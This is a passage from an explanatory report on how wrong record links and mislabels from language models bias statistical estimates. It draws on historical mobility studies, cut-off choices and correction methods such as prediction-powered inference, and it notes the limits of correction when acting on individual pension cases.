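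The shrinkage also depends on where the errors fall. In *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, Bukke and Slawski (2025) simulated 1,000 linked records, of which about 30% were linked wrongly, mostly those with low values of the explanatory variable. The slope was only about 12% too flat, because the wrong matches came from the same end of the scale as the right ones. But the 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true slope in 95% of repetitions, contained it in none of the 1,000 repetitions.

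#### When the error goes the other way

Errors that are more common in one group than another can exaggerate a difference between the groups. In another of Bukke and Slawski's simulations, the slope was −1.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other, and wrong links were much more common in the second group. These links flattened the second group's slope further, so the measured difference was 1.18 instead of 1.

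In studies of cause and effect, it also matters which facts are in which file. Slawski (2025) works out three cases in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*, assuming that wrong links are random. Suppose the office wants to know whether a training course raises earnings, and must allow for people's backgrounds because better-qualified people may be more likely to attend.

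If background and attendance are in one file and earnings are in the other, the estimated effect shrinks by exactly the share of wrong links. If only background comes from the other file, wrong links don't distort the estimate when everyone was equally likely to attend, because each person's attendance and earnings stay together. If some people were more likely to attend than others, the office adjusts for a stranger's background when a link is wrong, and the estimate can be too high or too low. If only attendance comes from the other file, the estimate can also be too high or too low, unless everyone had a 50% chance of attending, in which case it shrinks by the share of wrong links.

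### What happened to estimates of social mobility

The best evidence from real records comes from American economic history, where researchers link people across censuses by name, age and state of birth. Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, tested the methods these studies commonly use. They started with the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina and looked for the same boys in the 1940 census. Trained staff also linked the boys by hand. Where a method disagreed with the hand link, two reviewers compared both links with other close candidates, without knowing which was which.

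The reviewers rejected 15% to 37% of the links that the main automated methods had made, and 4% of the hand links. Bailey and colleagues then estimated how closely sons' wages followed their fathers'. By hand linkage, the income elasticity was 0.24, which means that fathers who earned 10% more had sons who earned about 2.4% more. The fathers' links stayed the same throughout, so the differences come from how the sons were linked:

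| How the sons were linked | Links that reviewers rejected | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4% | 0.24 |
| Statistical method, strict cut-offs | 15% | about 0.19 |
| Names as written, uncommon names only | 20% | within 0.01 of 0.24 |
| Machine learning | 29% to 34% | statistically the same as 0.24 |
| Equally good candidates all kept, with equal weights | 50% to 67% | 0.19 to 0.11 |

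An elasticity estimate that is too low makes the United States of 1940 look more mobile than it was. A historian who kept every tied candidate might conclude that a father's income mattered half as much as it did.

The table doesn't follow the simple rule, though. With 20% random errors, the third method should have given an elasticity of about 0.19. Its false links alone had an elasticity of 0.15, so the wrong men evidently resembled the right ones. The machine-learning method made more false links, but they resembled the true ones even more closely. When Bailey and colleagues kept only the correct links, every method gave roughly 0.23.

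The strict method made the fewest false links of the automated methods, but its estimate was still 20% too low. This was partly because the sons it linked were not representative. When the researchers reweighted the links to resemble all the birth certificates, the shortfall halved.

These figures come from the manuscript version, which reports shrinkage of up to 20% for the main methods. The published abstract reports up to 29%, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The hand links are also imperfect, although the methods had broadly similar error rates on artificial records whose true links were known. Other economic historians, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2019), are more optimistic about the methods. In *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, they found several that produced fewer than 5% false positives, and concluded that automated linking performs well. But they also describe a trade-off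 between false positives and the number of true matches found, so methods with low error rates can produce a smaller and possibly less typical sample.

### When a stricter cut-off makes the result worse

*Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the cut-off for accepting matches can introduce a new bias. Researchers will probably raise it once they learn that false matches flatten results. But a very strict rule keeps only the people who are easy to identify, such as those with an unusual combination of age, ethnicity and height. If the effect under study is different for them, the estimate moves away from the truth.

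The researchers tested this on data from an American study of women's health. One file recorded the characteristics of 1,393 women and whether they had taken up physical activity. The other held later measurements for 1,836 women, and 1,194 women were in both files. The researchers knew the true links because the data included an identifier, but they gave the matching programs only ethnicity, age, height, body mass index and part of the identifier.

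Among the true links, physical activity lowered the hormone DHEA-S by about 18 units. With a cut-off of 0.82, the programs linked about 500 women, and about 10% of the links were wrong. The better estimation methods came within about 2 to 9 units of the true effect. With a stricter cut-off of 0.95, the estimates reversed sign, showing an increase of about 15 units.

These results come from a single data set, and the estimates were noisy. At a cut-off of 0.82, repeating the linkage 100 times moved most of them by 7 to 18 units, which is nearly as large as the effect. Activity had no effect on bone density, the other outcome, so wrong links had nothing to dilute, and most methods correctly gave values near zero.

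A simulation in the same paper shows the trade-off under cleaner conditions, with 400 true links to find. At a cut-off of 0.5, the programs made 290 to 330 links, of which 15% were wrong. At 0.95, they made 110 to 130, of which 3% were wrong. Ordinary estimates were still far off at the stricter cut-off. The error was about a tenth as large when the researchers used the linked people to model how the outcome depended on people's characteristics, then applied that model to everyone in the first file. Methods that gave more weight to under-represented people failed because some kinds of people had no links left.

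Robach and colleagues suggest trying a range of cut-offs, comparing the linked people with the whole first file at each one, and choosing the strictest cut-off at which the two groups still look alike. If that leaves too few people or too many false links, the researcher should abandon the analysis. An office can do most of this without knowing the true links, but it needs the scores of all the links and a way to estimate the share of false matches, such as adding invented records.

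### Correcting the analysis afterwards

An analyst who receives only a finished list of links can do little about the errors. Doidge and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever does the linking keep the less certain links and pass on a match weight or an estimated accuracy for each one. Analysts can then try different cut-offs without seeing anyone's name or address.

A slope weakened by wrong links can be corrected by dividing it by the share of links that are true matches. If 20% of the links are wrong and the measured slope is £320, dividing by 0.80 gives back £400. This correction needs only the false match share, but it works only if the wrong links are random. It would turn the almost correct elasticity in the third row of the mobility table into roughly 0.3.

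Correcting a slope for wrong links also requires a good estimate of the share of links that are wrong. *FlexRL*, by Robach and colleagues, compared several linkage programs on small simulated files. For one program, fastLink, 30% of the links were wrong, and two ways of estimating that share gave 37% and 33%. For another, fedmatch, 51% were wrong, but the estimates were 10% and 8%. If the true slope were £400, an analyst who relied on the 10% estimate would correct an observed slope of £196 to only £218.

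Enamorado, Fifield and Imai's *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records* presents a method that can link millions of records and adjust later analyses for uncertainty about the links. The general idea is to keep the plausible candidates and weight each by its match probability. The analyst needs all the candidates and well-calibrated probabilities.

The results depend on how the analyst uses the weights. Suppose a payroll record could belong to either of two claimants, one with 10 years of work and one with 20, and both are equally likely. The simple approach enters both pairs, each with half weight. Bailey and colleagues show that this has the same expected result as picking one at random, so half of the evidence from that record is wrong and the slope still shrinks, as it did in the last row of the mobility table.

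The alternative is to average first and enter the payroll record once, with 15 years of work. If the probabilities are right, earnings will on average match what is expected for 15 years of work, and the slope doesn't shrink. Lahiri and Larsen proposed a correction of this kind in 2005. Bailey and colleagues warn that the correction is unbiased only if the match probability is unrelated to the explanatory variable, which often isn't true of historical records, where names are associated with income.

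**Multiple imputation** treats uncertain links as missing data. A program draws perhaps 20 complete versions of the linked file. The Kowalska pair, with a match probability of 0.71, would be linked in about 14 of them. The analyst runs the same analysis on each version, averages the results, and widens the margin of error to reflect the variation between versions. If each version gives a slope with a standard error of £20, and the 20 slopes have a standard deviation of £15, the combined standard error is about £25.

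This fixes the overconfidence that comes from treating uncertain links as certain, but it doesn't necessarily fix the slope. If the program draws links using match probabilities alone, every version still links people to strangers at the usual rate. To remove the shrinkage, the program also has to use the relationship between work history and earnings when it draws the links.

**Mixture models** need only the linked file. They assume that each row is either a true match, which follows the relationship under study, or a false one, whose outcome belongs to someone else. The EM algorithm estimates how likely each row is to be false from how badly it fits that relationship, and gives less weight to rows that are probably false. Including a variable that predicts false links, such as the match score, helps.

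Older corrections for link errors assumed that the errors were unrelated to the variables in the study. Bukke and Slawski's new correction drops that assumption. In their simulation with 30% wrong links, the older correction raised the share of confidence intervals containing the true slope from 0% to 68%, and the new one raised it to 98%.

The simulation favoured the new method, however, because the explanatory variable accounted for about 94% of the variation in the outcome, so wrong matches were easy to spot. A father's income predicts a son's far less well, so many false links would look ordinary. The method is also slow, because its running time grows with the square of the number of rows. If 1,000 rows take two minutes, 100,000 take about two weeks.

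Joint Bayesian models estimate the links and the relationship together, so the uncertainty about one carries into the other. The analyst needs both original files, including the identifying fields, which many data centres deliberately withhold from researchers. Letting the study variables influence the links also risks circularity because, as Robach and colleagues point out, the linkage then tends to favour pairs that fit the relationship the researcher is looking for.

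**A checked sample** of links is the most practical option for an office that already spot-checks its decisions. Slawski uses one to correct estimates of cause and effect. Analysing only the links that the reviewer found to be correct can still give a biased answer. Suppose a training course raises earnings by £1,000 for younger people and £400 for older people, and the sample contains 100 of each. If half of the younger people's links are wrong and all of the older people's are right, the average effect among the correct links is £600, but the true average is £700. Counting each correct younger link twice gives the true average, because it makes up for the half that were dropped.

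Slawski's method estimates these weights from the sample and assumes the reviewer is always right, so the sample should go to the clerks with the best evidence.

### When a language model supplies the labels

The same problem arises when a language model sorts 50,000 letters into complaints and other mail, and an analyst treats the labels as data. A mislabelled letter distorts a comparison more than a random wrong link does, because it lands in the opposite group and reduces the measured difference instead of only adding noise. If complaints and other letters are equally common and the model mislabels 10% of each, any measured difference between them, such as in reply time, shrinks by 20%.

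Uneven errors can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose the analyst has 25,000 letters from fluent writers and 25,000 from people writing in a second language, and 24% of the letters in each group are complaints. The model recognises 90% of complaints in both groups, but it mistakes 5% of the other letters for complaints when the writer is fluent and 15% when the writer isn't. It is right about 90% of the time overall, which many teams would accept. But the analyst will find that 25.4% of fluent writers complained and 33.0% of the others did, a false gap of 7.6 points with a margin of error of less than one point. More letters would narrow the margin of error without removing the gap.

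#### Using a few hundred human labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the result, as well as to report the model's accuracy. In **prediction-powered inference**, the analyst calculates the result from the model's labels on every letter, then adds the average of the human label minus the model label across the sample.

Here the model labels 29.2% of all letters as complaints. If people label 500 random letters, the model's share on those letters should be about 5.2 points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate is 24%. Its margin of error is about 2.8 points, compared with 3.7 points using the 500 human labels alone. Adding the model's labels therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as adding roughly 400 human labels would. If the model were much worse, the corrected estimate would be noisier than one based only on the human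 labels, but newer versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor model's labels less weight.

The corrected estimate of the gap between the two kinds of writer is around zero, with a margin of about 5.4 points. This margin is much wider than the original, but it reflects what the office knows. The office would need more human labels or a better model to detect a real gap of 3 points.

**Design-based supervised learning** applies the same idea to each letter, so that the analyst can then run an ordinary regression. Letters outside the sample keep the model's label, 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. For letters in the sample, the corrected value is

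model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being in the sample

When a person checks 500 letters out of 50,000, each letter has a 1% probability of being checked. If the model labels a letter 1 and the person labels it 0, the corrected value is 1 − 1/0.01, or −99. This value makes no sense for a single letter, but it represents about 100 similar unchecked mistakes, and the average over all letters comes out right.

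Like the office's spot checks, the method needs a recorded sampling probability for every letter and correct human labels. It doesn't require an explanation of why the model makes mistakes.

Robach and colleagues tried a version of prediction-powered inference on linked data, using a statistical model to predict each woman's health outcome. For DHEA-S, the estimate came within about 2 or 3 units of the true effect, the best result among the methods that tried to generalise to the whole first file. In their simulation, however, the same correction did worse than the plain outcome model. This may be partly because the correction used linked records in place of human labels, and some of those links were wrong.

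#### Results that depend on the model or the prompt

Without a correction, the result can depend on settings unrelated to the question. In the earlier tests on guessing voters' race, a different reasoning setting or a shorter prompt cut some models' accuracy by more than half. A researcher who used the models' labels to compare turnout between racial groups could get very different results for the same voters.

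This also lets a researcher pick a favourable result, perhaps without realising it. Someone who tries ten prompts and reports the one with the clearest result will often report the prompt whose errors favour the hypothesis. A correction based on human labels reduces this problem, because every prompt should then give the same answer within its margin of error. If two prompts give gaps of 7.6 and −3 points before correction, both should give a gap near zero afterwards. As with cut-offs, the researcher should still choose the prompt before looking at the result, or report all of them.

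### Correcting a number and undoing a decision

The office can apply most of these methods years later if it has kept its candidate links, its scores and a checked sample. But they all correct a statistic, and none identifies the people affected by the errors. The formula for the death register recovers the true 2.0% exactly, but it doesn't show which 490 of the 2,290 flagged people are alive. If the office has stopped the pensions of everyone flagged, it has to look into all 2,290 cases or wait for people to complain.

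Even a search that finds everyone whose payment was wrongly stopped will come too late for some of them. The office can pay the arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction. Statistical correction doesn't help these people either, because it works by letting errors cancel out, and a person whose payment was wrongly stopped gains nothing from a missed match elsewhere. The office can therefore reasonably link records first and adjust afterwards when it produces statistics, but it has to check the individual link before it acts on a person's case.

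Links made for one purpose can cause errors when another team reuses them. Suppose the statistics team links claimants to the death register with a low cut-off, because false and missed links then roughly cancel out. If the payments team later uses that file to stop payments to everyone marked "true" in the "deceased" column, it will stop payments to people who are alive. The hand-over record should therefore state that the links are for statistics only, and the payments rule should reject any link that scores below the rule's own cut-off.

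Corrected statistics can also affect individuals if someone feeds them back into the matching. If a joint model estimates that claimants from one region often move abroad, it will raise the match probability for every claimant from that region. This can improve an estimate of how many people have left. But if the office used the raised probability to stop Ms Kowalska's payment, it would be acting partly on what other people had done.
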